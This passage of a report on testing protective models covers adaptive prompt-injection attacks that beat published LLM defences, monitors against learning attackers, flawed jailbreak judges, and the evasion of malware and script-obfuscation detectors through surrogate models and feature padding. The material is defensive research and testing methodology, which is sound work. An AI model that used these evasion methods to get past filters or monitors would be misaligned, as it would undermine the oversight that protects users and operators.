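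It is less clear that the monitor helps, because chance could explain part of the difference between 31 and 19 broken tasks, and testers also made fewer attempts when the monitor was in place. But a separate experiment supports it. On fixed attacks, extra protections of this kind did little for the hardened model, and some made it worse. When OpenAI trained an attacker model against the hardened one, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily, and the monitor slowed that climb considerably. A team that tested only fixed attacks might have removed a layer that helps against an attacker who learns.

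### Twelve defences that looked secure

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues compared fixed attacks with attacks adapted to each of 12 published defences. The defences included special training, carefully worded prompts, separate filters and hidden checks. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

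The results of fixed and adaptive tests on GPT-5 Mini show how little a fixed test can reveal. Both tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an assistant uses tools such as email and a calendar. The fixed test used a standard attack template from AgentDojo. In the adaptive test, a program used a language model to write and revise attacks, with up to 800 queries for each goal.

| Defence added to GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search |
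|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 42% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 77% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 61% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 66% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, so its results could not show whether a defence was useful. The adaptive search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, although the Protect AI figure excludes some goals that were impossible to achieve with that filter in place.

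PIGuard, a filter, reduced the attacker's success but also stopped the assistant from completing many ordinary tasks. Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, did about as well without that side effect. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the search beat Spotlighting 99% of the time, so a result for one model may not apply to another.

The search program had access to the filters' confidence scores, which many outsiders would lack. Nasr and colleagues also assumed plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Even so, the successful searches in the table were short, with a median of 38 to 110 queries depending on the defence.

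### People compared with automated search

The same researchers ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

This compares a crowd with a single run of the program. Usually fewer than 500 people tried any one scenario, but together they still had far more chances than the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would improve the program's results considerably.

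A company with a public assistant faces something like the crowd. Two or three hired testers may get results closer to the program's 69% than to 100%, so a scenario they fail to break may still be vulnerable.

The contest also shows why success rates per attempt are hard to interpret. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. This difference is more likely to come from participants making different numbers of submissions than from the filter helping attackers. The contest rewarded short attacks, so participants who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

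### When the judge is wrong

A malware tester can run an altered file to see whether it still works. Language model testers have to judge whether a response counts as a successful attack, and in large tests they usually do this with another model or a simple search for certain phrases.

*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, which the scoring program had mistaken for compliance. The paper calculates how far to trust a reported success:

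share of reported successes that are real = *πη* / (*πη* + (1 − *π*)*φ*)

Here *π* is the share of attempts that really succeed, *η* is the judge's detection rate and *φ* is its false positive rate. The paper's rough estimates for phrase-matching judges are 0.9 for *η* and 0.3 for *φ*. If 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, such a judge counts 45 of them as successes, along with 285 of the 950 failures. The measured attack success rate would be 33% when the true rate is 5%, and only 14% of the reported successes would be real.

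The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the older model as more vulnerable (4.4% versus 1.9%), and another rated the newer one as more vulnerable (7.7% versus 3.5%). Human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% for the older model and 5.0% for the newer one.

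The judge that favoured the older model had flagged 34 of the newer model's responses that the human labeller had not, and 32 of these looked like refusals, mostly to requests about bombs or weapons. One person supplied all the human labels, so they are useful for comparison but not definitive. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two Claude models.

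*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them only slightly better than chance on average. That result applies to difficult cases, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded obvious refusals. By the paper's counts, the labellers considered 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22%, although it swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.

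Such errors matter more when an attack makes many attempts. One attack in that study made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and researchers normally count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless responses. In one comparison, this attack seemed to be the most successful, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

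Guo and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing tasks that a short program could check, such as whether a response contains a particular PIN. In one of their examples, a model correctly answered in JSON, as its rules required, but a language model used as a judge still counted the attack as a success. However, no short program can decide whether medical advice is dangerous. Simple checks can also fail, and the organisers of the public contest used human judges to settle appeals. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, which is a sensible minimum for any success a tester intends to report.

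### What a much longer list adds

Automated tools can produce far more attacks than people can write. Shbita and colleagues at IBM used one called ARES to test LLMON, a defence that marks instructions and data with special symbols. LLMON trains a model to carry out only the instructions it is explicitly told to execute. ARES applied eight attack strategies to expand 808 starting prompts into about 15,000. In the most advanced strategy, an attacker model held a conversation of up to 20 turns with the target, and another model judged whether the attack had succeeded.

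The table gives attack success rates for the larger of two models. The ordinary version was trained conventionally on comparable data. ARES reports the share of attacks that fail, so the table shows 100% minus its figures.

| Test | Ordinary version | LLMON version |
|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark, instructions hidden in text | 96.3% | 0.02% |
| Published benchmark, instructions hidden in tool results | 52.8% | 3.1% |
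| ARES, hidden instructions | 99.3% | 20.2% |
| ARES, direct requests from the user | 90.8% | 67.3% |
| ARES, conversations of up to 20 turns | 85.0% | 63.0% |

On the published benchmarks, LLMON appears to have almost solved prompt injection. Tests with ARES confirmed a large improvement, but about one hidden instruction in five still worked. The tests also included direct requests and long conversations, which the two benchmarks did not cover, and most of those attacks succeeded. Shbita and colleagues expected this, because LLMON separates instructions from data and cannot help when the harmful instruction comes from the user. They recommend using LLMON as one of several layers of defence.

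The 15,000 prompts are less varied than they might seem, since they average almost 19 for each starting prompt. The designers also chose the strategies in advance, and only the long conversations adapted to the model's replies. The success rate of those conversations depends on which model judged them. ARES is therefore good for finding which known kinds of attack a defence handles badly, but it can't be expected to produce a new kind, as a person might.

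Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, cite experience with 100 AI products in which automation increased coverage but did not remove the need for human oversight. They also warn that a success rate may vary between sessions, so a tester should run the same attacks several times.

### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

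Defenders can reply that no security measure stops everyone, and that a defence is worthwhile if it makes attacks cost more than they are worth. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers but would not call any of the 12 defences robust.

Needing more attempts hinders an attacker most when each one carries a risk. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending harmful requests to commercial models often led to account suspensions. Suppose a provider has a 1% chance of closing an attacker's account after each attempt. With the 1.1% success rate per attempt from the first column of OpenAI's results, the attacker would succeed before losing the account about half the time. With the hardened model's 0.22%, this falls to about 18%. These figures are rough because real attackers learn as they go, but they show how hardening and monitoring can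 reinforce each other.

The argument is weaker when an attacker can practise in private and reuse what works, as phishers can. Even 448 attempts would be little work for an attacker who could then send the same hidden instructions in thousands of emails. OpenAI's bounties discouraged the testers from sharing methods, so the study doesn't measure how quickly a successful attack would spread.

The damage a single successful attack can do also matters. An occasional failure may be tolerable in an assistant that only summarises web pages, but not in one that can transfer money. Rehberger's 2024 advice still seems right for the second kind, because even the hardened model failed against some testers.

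Some newer designs limit what an injected instruction can do instead of trying to recognise it. The assistant selects its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so the text cannot add new ones. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attacks would inevitably have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. But such an assistant can't handle tasks where the next step depends on what it reads, such as carrying out a list of requests in an email.

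## Planning, running and reporting a test of a protective model

Several of the results above were hard to interpret because nobody had decided in advance what counted as a success, how many tries the attacker had, or whether the target was a model or the whole system around it. A tester can settle most of this before sending the first input. *AI security testing*, a free guide from the AI Exchange project of the software security non-profit OWASP, sets out a general order of work, from defining objectives to retesting after repairs. For a protective model, the tester gets permission, writes a threat model, measures the defence on unaltered inputs, attacks it, checks that the attacks are valid, tests the whole system, reports the results, and retests with new attacks. Each step should leave a record that someone else can check.

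Suppose a company wants to test the malware detector on its staff laptops.

### Permission and its limits

The tester first needs written permission from someone entitled to give it. The company can authorise attacks on its own laptops, but if the detector sends files to the vendor's servers for scoring, the vendor must also agree. The signed authorisation lists the systems and accounts the tester may attack, the dates, the maximum query rate, the rules for handling data, and the people who can stop the test.

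Acting in good faith gives a tester without this document only partial legal protection. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It also applies only to work on security flaws, and the dispute over CVE entries showed that people disagree about whether a model's weakness counts as one. A tester who extracts an encrypted model from a product also has to consider section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking technical protections on software. Its current exemption for good-faith security research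 runs until October 2027.

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime, and it originally contained no defence for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one. A tester in the UK should check whether that defence has become law, and get written permission even if it has.

Some vendors publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. The tester needs to check that the promise covers attacks on the model, because some policies cover only ordinary software bugs.

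Licence terms can restrict an otherwise lawful test. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) compares two machine-learning detectors with four commercial antivirus products. It labels the products AV1 to AV4 because their licences barred naming them in a published comparison, and similar restrictions ruled out using VirusTotal. Violating such a term is usually a breach of contract, not a crime, but the vendor may sue or close the account.

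Samples can also contain personal data. Emails do, and malware sometimes carries documents stolen from earlier victims. Data protection law in the EU and the UK requires testers to have a lawful reason for using such data and to use no more than necessary, with stricter rules for face data used to identify people. Testers can avoid much of the problem by using invented emails and, as iBeta does for its liveness tests, consenting volunteers. They also have to decide whether samples may leave their own systems. Fleshman and colleagues switched off any cloud features that could upload their files, which kept the data private but meant they did not test the products as most customers use them.

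Creating a test sample for a filter meant to block child sexual abuse material can be a crime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, bans certain AI systems that generate such material. It says the ban should not prevent red teaming to check compliance where national law provides a defence, so the tester needs legal advice for each country involved.

### The threat model, and what MITRE ATLAS adds

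A written threat model can fit on one page. For the laptop test, it might describe a criminal who wants an employee to run known malware, has bought the same detector, sees only its verdicts, and will give up on a file after 200 tries. The limit of 200 is a judgement about the attacker's patience. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends setting such limits by what the relevant attacker is able and willing to spend.

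The page should also state what result the owner would accept. Under the OWASP procedure, a system fails if the tester finds a feasible input that causes unacceptable harm. According to the guide, one such input may be enough in some uses, while others require a series of them. A malware detector that already misses 2% of unaltered files would fail any test that allowed no misses, so the company might decide that altered files may evade detection no more than 10% of the time. The company has to choose this limit before seeing the results.

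Testers can use MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue that includes the Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases, to avoid overlooking a kind of attack. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the May 2026 release had roughly 101 techniques in 16 groups. Two of the groups are specific to AI. One covers the attacker's access to the model, and the other covers preparation, such as training a surrogate.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and other grades reflect stronger evidence. Testers deciding whether to copy known criminals or assume a stronger attacker can use these grades to cover the well-evidenced techniques first and record which of the others they left out.

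The catalogue now changes quickly, so a threat model should name the release it is based on. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that releases are now monthly and that more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies were added during the latest phase of one project. The same project has begun producing playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. But testers can't learn from a list of techniques how often an attack works on a particular product, or how many files to try.

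### Measuring the defence before attacking it

The tester next runs unaltered files through the detector. In the example, it catches 294 of 300 malicious files, or 98%, and flags 30 of 3,000 harmless ones, or 1%. The number of harmless files matters as much as the percentage, because one false alarm in 100 files is also 1% but would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.4%. The tester records these counts as the baseline, along with a list of the files and the product's version and settings.

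Fleshman and colleagues based an early protocol for comparing detectors on this step. They thought comparing raw accuracy would be unfair because the detectors had been trained on different data and the antivirus vendors might already have seen the test malware. They therefore measured each detector's accuracy on about 80,000 files, altered the files, and measured how much the accuracy changed. For a detector *C*, a file *x* with correct label *y*, and an alteration φ that should not change the label, they compared how often *C*(*x*) = *y* with how often *C*(φ(*x*)) = *y*.

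One of their attacks hid malicious code in 13,560 harmless programs. Their simpler machine-learning model flagged 14.9% of these programs before the code was added and 15.3% afterwards, a rise of only 0.4 percentage points. Without the baseline, the 15.3% would have looked like weak but real detection.

In another test, a program made up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files. Of these, 783 got past AV1 and 130 got past AV3, but only 3 got past the simpler machine-learning model and 20 past the other, a MalConv network. The number evading each antivirus product kept rising with more changes, while the number evading each model levelled off after three or four. A report is more useful if it shows how success grows with the number of changes or queries, because the final success rate alone would hide this difference.

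Fleshman and colleagues concluded that machine learning might be better than antivirus products at catching altered malware. But the two models also wrongly flagged 7.9% and 9.3% of harmless files, against 1.5% for AV3, and a detector that flags more of everything has an advantage in such a test. Comparing all the detectors at the same false positive rate would have been fairer. The attacks were also automatic and assumed almost no knowledge of the models. A year later, with white-box access, Fleshman got all 50 malicious files past two other MalConv networks in the 2019 evasion contest. The protocol is still a good way to compare detectors under a stated attack, but its result is weak evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who studies the model.

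### Attacking with stated access and a stated number of queries

The tester now picks 50 of the 294 detected files at random. Choosing files that look easy to alter, or 50 variants of one easily altered malware family, would inflate the success rate. The sample excludes files the detector missed at the start, because an attacker has no need to alter them.

The OWASP AI Exchange suggests trying the most powerful attack first. If an attacker could realistically obtain the model's parameters, the tester uses them. If not, or if that attack fails, the tester works from the model's answers alone, then prepares attacks on a surrogate model, and finally tries changes based on knowledge of the subject.

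The guide illustrates this with a model that estimates a horse's age from a photo. Outsiders are very unlikely to obtain the model itself, and the tester finds nothing harmful with attacks that use only its answers. But there is a database of horse photos labelled with ages, and the expected attacker is an expert with several days available. The tester therefore trains a surrogate model on the database and uses it to find an altered photo that would make the real model fail harmfully.

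Under the guide, a tester who has found a harmful input can skip the later kinds of attack. This saves time if one success is enough to fail the system, but it doesn't produce a success rate. In the laptop test, the company wants a rate, so the tester has to try all 50 files, with the same limit of 200 tries for each.

The tester should log every query with the time, the file, the change and the answer. The owner can use the log to check whether the tester kept to the agreed limits and whether the product detected hundreds of similar files arriving in a row. The OWASP procedure assesses the system's ability to limit or stop the search and the chance of building a usable surrogate model.

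Tool kits supply ready-made attacks. According to the guide's reviews, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, originally from IBM, covers images, text, sound, video and tables, while TextAttack handles only text. For language models, the guide includes reviews of Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's garak and Promptfoo, among others. These reviews date from late 2024, when one of the tools had already gone months without an update, so testers should check a tool's current state before relying on it.

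The guide warns that such tools often rely on attacks that researchers have already published. The tools are useful for repeating a test and for quickly finding weaknesses that any attacker could find. For malware, a general tool kit may find only feature values that fool the model, and the tester then has to build a working program with those values. A tester who only runs a tool kit is limited to a fixed list of attacks, so the plan should reserve time for a person to study the failures and change the method.

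### Checking validity and calculating the result

In the example, 20 of the 50 altered files get past the detector. The tester runs those 20 in a sandbox and finds that 6 no longer work. This leaves 14 valid bypasses, so the attack success rate is 28% (14/50), rather than the 40% obtained by counting the detector's verdicts alone.

The evasion contests showed that a sandbox check can be wrong, so the tester should also run the unaltered originals, which ought to work, and a deliberately broken file, which ought to fail. In the validity record, the tester notes what happened to each file and how they decided whether it was valid.

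Malware that no longer works shouldn't count as a successful attack if it gets past the detector, because it doesn't help the attacker. Fleshman and colleagues argued that detecting such files is still useful because someone built them to do harm, which is a reasonable view of what a detector should do.

Running the 30 blocked files as well can show how often the detector misses a working altered file. Suppose 9 of them are broken. Only 35 of the 50 altered files then work, and 14 of those, or 40%, get past the detector. The 28% figure measures how often an attempt to alter a file produces one that both works and gets past the detector. Both figures are legitimate, but testers have to state which one they are reporting.

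When a language model is connected to other tools, the best way to confirm that an attack worked is often to check whether the intended action took place. The OWASP guide gives the example of a support ticket with a hidden instruction to reveal a database password. The tester checks whether the model called the password tool and then sent data outside, which is more reliable than searching its answer for suspicious words.

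With only 50 files, the success rate is uncertain. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For an observed share *p* among *n* files, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With *p* = 0.28 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 17% to 42%. Even the lower end is above the 10% the company would accept, so the detector fails.

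If the 50 files are representative, the detector would catch about 71% of malware altered in this way (0.98 × (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.71). Based on the interval for the success rate, the range is about 57% to 81%. These figures assume that an equally skilled attacker alters every file in the same way, so they are not a forecast of how much malware will get through next month.

If no file had got through, the company could not have concluded that the attack never works. If the true success rate were 5.8%, all 50 attempts would fail about one time in twenty, since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. To rule out a rate above 1% by the same standard, the tester would need 299 failures in a row.

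### Testing the whole system

So far the tester has attacked only the detector. To find out what an attacker could achieve, the tester sends the 14 working files to a test laptop by the normal route, with the usual settings and every protection switched on. The OWASP guide likewise recommends attacking a language model through the system's own interface, so that the test includes the system's filters. It also recommends hiding instructions in a document and putting it through the real import process.

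Suppose the mail filter stops 5 of the 14 files and behaviour monitoring stops another 4 when they run. The remaining 5 cause damage, which is 10% of the original 50, with an interval from about 4% to 21%. The tester records which layer stopped each file. The tester also records whether anyone responded to the alarm, because an analyst who isolates the laptop within a minute may prevent most of the harm.

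The 10% is probably too optimistic, because the tester adapted the files only to the detector. A real attacker would next study the mail filter and the behaviour monitor. The later layers also need testing on their own, because attacks that an earlier layer stops never reach them. For an assistant that can use tools, the OWASP guide recommends bypassing the model and sending forbidden commands directly to the component that checks permissions. This test will reveal whether that component relies on the model to refuse such commands.

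### What the report contains

A reader of the report should be able to repeat the test and judge how far its result applies. For the laptop test, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | product and model version, threshold, settings; cloud scoring on, with the vendor's agreement |
| Attacker | owns the product, sees only verdicts, up to 200 tries per file |
| Unaltered files | 294 of 300 malicious files caught, 30 of 3,000 harmless files flagged |
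| Past the detector | 20 of 50 altered files, of which 14 worked: 28% (17% to 42%) |
| Past every layer | 5 of 50 altered files: 10% (4% to 21%) |
| Agreed limit | 10% past the detector: failed |
| Not tested | poisoning, other file types, attacks adapted to the later layers |
| Restricted annex | altered files, changes made, query log, sandbox results |

The annex is separate because the altered files in it would be as useful to a criminal as to the engineers fixing the product. Any wider disclosure follows the routes described for the Proofpoint case.

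Testers can easily neglect the entry for what they left out. The OWASP guide treats gaps in coverage as findings. For AI agents, it calls for reports to give the steps for reproducing a result and how often it occurred, rather than a single pass or fail. For a chatbot, Srivastava and colleagues suggest separate success rates for attacks related to its job and for unrelated ones. A combined rate could hide, for example, that a bank's assistant resists every question about explosives but discloses a customer's balance.

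The report also has to explain how serious each finding is. The OWASP guide tells testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks, and not to dismiss an attack that rarely succeeds if it would do great harm. Letting five files in 50 get past the model may be tolerable on a laptop that holds nothing important, but not on one that can approve payments.

For testers who want a checklist, OWASP also publishes the *AI Testing Guide*, first released in November 2025. Its repository contains separate tests for matters such as how a model copes with new data and whether outsiders can find out what was in its training set. A tester can use the names and numbers of these tests to show what a report covers. As with ATLAS, a full checklist shows that the tester considered each topic but doesn't show whether the attacks were any good.

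### Retesting with fresh attacks

If the vendor retrains the detector and it now catches all 14 files, it may have learned something general about the attack, or it may only recognise those files. The tester should keep them as a regression test to check that later updates don't reopen the old weakness, but the main retest needs new files and testers who are free to change their method.

In 2018, Fleshman and colleagues warned that training a detector on a technique could improve its score against that technique without making it any better against new ones. They had trained a model to recognise programs altered by the code-hiding tool from their experiment, and it was 97.6% accurate. Once developers have trained on an attack, that attack may no longer be a valid measure of improvement.

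The OWASP guide tells owners to add protections and repeat the test until the system passes. If the attacks stay the same, the system will almost certainly pass eventually, because the developers can keep adjusting the model until it handles them. Even with fresh samples, a poor system can pass by luck if the owner repeats a small test often enough. The record of each retest should therefore include every earlier attempt.

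A fresh test can still be too small to show an improvement. If the tester draws another 50 detected files and makes 9 valid bypasses, the measured success rate falls from 28% to 18%, a drop of more than a third. But the new interval runs from about 10% to 31% and overlaps heavily with the first one. Even if the new version were no better, a difference this large would appear by chance almost a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real fall from 28% to 18%, the tester would need about 275 files in each round.

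The tester also has to repeat the baseline test. If the new version flags 90 of the 3,000 harmless files instead of 30, the vendor may have done little more than lower the threshold for flagging a file. Because retraining can change any verdict, the owner should schedule a smaller version of the test for every major update.

### Does the EU AI Act require such tests?

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. It mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. *Recital 76*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes cybersecurity as resilience against people who try to change a system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. But most protective models do not count as high-risk.

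The European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) lists remote biometric identification, such as cameras that search a crowd for known faces. It excludes systems used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as the face check a bank uses when someone opens an account. A recital from the European Union (2024) adds that biometric systems used solely for cybersecurity or the protection of personal data should not count as high-risk.

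The only other way antivirus engines and email filters could come under the Act is as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as a water supply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude systems used solely for cybersecurity, such as those that detect suspicious email addresses. The draft dates from May. Under the amending regulation, adopted in July, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Someone could argue that this includes a malware detector protecting a water company's pressure controls, although the Commission's distinction between safety and cybersecurity suggests otherwise.

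A filter around a language model is not on the list either, but it may be part of a system that is. The Commission's draft treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. If an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants, a filter that removes hidden instructions from their CVs would probably fall under Article 15 as part of the ranking system.

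These duties were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts that are already covered by EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The regulation also allows a high-risk system to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by satisfying certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

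For most of the defences tested in this field, the owner has to ask for a robustness test. According to the Commission's draft, operators of critical infrastructure may choose to buy systems that meet the high-risk requirements even when the law does not require it. Any other buyer can do the same by writing the test, the attacker's access and the acceptable attack success rate into the contract.

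## Skills, training and the effect of automation on the tester's job

An experienced penetration tester already has about half of the skills needed to test a machine-learning system's robustness. The rest come from data science.

### What carries over and what is new

| Skill | Task in a test | Familiar from ordinary testing? |
|---|---|---|
| File formats | altering a program or web page without breaking it | yes |
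| Protocols | finding where a system gives away a score, for example in an email header | yes |
| Reverse engineering | working out which features a detector measures | yes |
| Scoping | getting permission from the owner and from any vendor whose servers score the inputs | yes |
| Reporting | recording the attack so that someone else can repeat it | yes |
| Training and evaluating a classifier | building a surrogate model and checking how closely it matches the target | no |
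| Reading error rates | measuring the baseline, and noticing when a vendor has only moved the threshold | no |
| Designing experiments | finding out which change made the difference | no |
| Statistics | choosing how many files to test and calculating the range around the result | no |
| Data handling | removing duplicates and wrong labels, and keeping test files out of the training set | partly |

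Testers used familiar security skills to find a way to attack both Cylance's and Proofpoint's products. Skylight reverse-engineered Cylance's antivirus software, and Landers and Pearce began their work on Proofpoint with a score they had noticed in an email header. The new machine-learning skills matter most when a tester has to interpret a result.

Designing experiments is probably harder than it sounds, because testers can rarely see why a real system blocked something. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's defences against spam as they stood in 2022. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users. Only the fourth checks the content. An attacker usually can't tell which layer blocked a post, and identical posts may get different responses. If a tester rewords a blocked post and it then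 goes through, the new wording may not be the reason. The tester has to send both versions several times, under the same conditions, before drawing a conclusion.

Testers also need to adjust the wording of their reports. The same researchers found that the phrase "adversarial attack" often confuses security staff, who reasonably ask whether any attacks are not adversarial. Referring to "files altered to evade the detector" avoids the problem.

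### Building three detectors

In *Learning Machine Learning Part 1* (2022), Will Schroeder, a researcher at the security company SpecterOps, writes that he had expected to get a working grasp of machine learning in a few months, but it took him about two years.

Schroeder's project was to detect obfuscated scripts in PowerShell, a scripting language for managing Windows computers. Obfuscating a script means rewriting it to make it hard for people and software to read. Attackers often do this, but an obfuscated script is not necessarily malicious. Schroeder started from Revoke-Obfuscation, a detector that Daniel Bohannon and Lee Holmes had released in 2017. It measured 4,998 features of a script.

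He first read about 10,000 labelled scripts by hand and found activity logs, programs in other languages, duplicates and non-text files among them. There were also too few obfuscated examples, so he took about 100 functions from four security tools and ran them repeatedly through an obfuscation program, which produced more than 1,000 new samples.

Next he reduced the number of features. A common rule of thumb calls for about ten samples per feature, and he had far fewer. In the training data, 1,549 features had the same value for every script, so they could not help tell scripts apart. He eventually kept 446 features. Dropping the rest improved accuracy on his data, but he warned that some of the dropped features might matter if someone wrote an obfuscation program that worked differently.

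Schroeder then trained three types of model and tested them on 2,941 scripts he had set aside. In the table, the error counts for the last two models are calculated from their accuracy.

| Detector | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear model | 96.91% | 91 (51 false alarms, 40 misses) |
| New linear model | 97.86% | 63 (13 false alarms, 50 misses) |
| Neural network | 98.40% | 47 |
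| Boosted decision trees | 98.67% | 39 |

The two linear models show why accuracy is not enough. About half of the scripts were normal, so the new model wrongly flagged roughly 0.9% of them and the original 3.5%. In a company that runs 10,000 normal scripts a day, the new model would raise about 90 false alarms and the original about 350. But the new model missed ten more obfuscated scripts. Schroeder would accept such misses in a detector that is one of several layers, but might not if he were searching for traces of a break-in.

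The decision trees made eight fewer errors than the neural network. The likelihood of a gap this large arising by chance depends on how many errors the two models shared. If they never failed on the same script, a gap of at least eight would occur by chance more than 40% of the time. If all 39 of the trees' errors were among the network's 47, it would occur less than 1% of the time. A tester who compares two detectors should therefore keep each detector's verdict on every file, not just the totals.

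Schroeder's test may also have been too easy. Each of his 100 functions produced about ten samples, and a random split would put some versions of a function in the training set and others in the test set. The models would then have been tested on close variants of scripts they had seen in training. Keeping all versions of a function in the same set avoids this.

### Attacking the detectors

In SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 2* (2022), Schroeder attacks his own models with white-box access, using one obfuscated script throughout. The linear model calculates the probability *p* that a script is obfuscated as follows:

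*s* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

Each *x* is a feature value and each *b* is a weight. Suppose a script has *s* = 3, which gives a probability of 95%. If each harmless addition lowers *s* by 0.5, seven of them bring *s* to −0.5 and the probability to 38%, below the 50% threshold. Schroeder looked up which features had strongly negative weights and added enough harmless material to get the script past the model.

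The same approach failed against the decision trees. One likely reason is that a tree only checks whether a feature is above or below a certain value, so adding more of the same material soon stops having any effect. Schroeder needed only a few changes against the neural network, but the trees required many different ones, which he chose with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular verdict.

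He concluded that he would use the decision trees in practice because they were the most accurate and the hardest to evade. This is a reasonable choice among the three models, but one script is weak evidence that decision trees are robust in general. He also mentioned another researcher who evaded a model of this type, trained on EMBER, by changing a file's time stamp.

Schroeder also tried ready-made attack algorithms, with poor results. Oddly, one that used only the model's outputs did better than two that used its internals. He suspected that he had scaled the feature values incorrectly. Errors like this are a serious risk for an inexperienced tester, because a faulty attack that fails looks just like a sound attack that fails against a robust detector.

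In SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022), the tester gave up access to the detectors' internals but still knew which features they measured. He had each detector label 3,000 new scripts and trained several surrogate models on the answers. He hoped to identify each detector's model type by seeing which surrogate's attacks transferred best, but he found no clear pattern. Scripts that got very low scores from a surrogate still failed against the real detector.

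Will Pearce, who had helped to copy Proofpoint's filter, made two suggestions that got Schroeder further. He suggested training the surrogate on the detector's probabilities instead of its verdicts, and changing what the attack algorithm chose. Schroeder had been using the algorithm to find better feature values, but he couldn't turn those values back into a working script. He now wrote a set of edits designed to preserve the script's function, and a search program tested combinations of them on the real detector to lower the score while adding as few characters as possible.

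Within 30 minutes, the program had lowered the neural network's probability to about 35% and made the script 23% longer. The altered script also fooled the linear model, but not the decision trees. Schroeder knew all 446 features and saw exact probabilities, so an attack on a product that hides both would probably take much longer. The second suggestion is still useful to any tester, because every candidate is a real script they can run.

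### How much mathematics does a tester need?

The organisers of the evasion contest were more encouraging about how much beginners need to learn. CUJO AI's *Call for Contestants to Compete in the Annual Machine Learning Security Evasion* (2022) includes an unattributed statement that there is "very little need" to understand models or their mathematics to begin evading them, and that curiosity and tenacity matter more. The statement also promotes Counterfit, a free Microsoft tool that provides a single interface to several existing attack tools.

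Schroeder's experience partly supports this. He writes that he lacks much of the formal mathematics, and he still evaded all three of his detectors. But he had also studied for two years and could ask an expert when he got stuck.

The teams Kaspersky entered in the 2021 contest had plenty of mathematical training. Two data scientists won the phishing track, and two others worked with a security expert on the malware track. The malware team began with the academic approach, using gradients to find better feature values. The altered files fooled the team's own models, including models of quite different types, but five of the six contest models still detected them.

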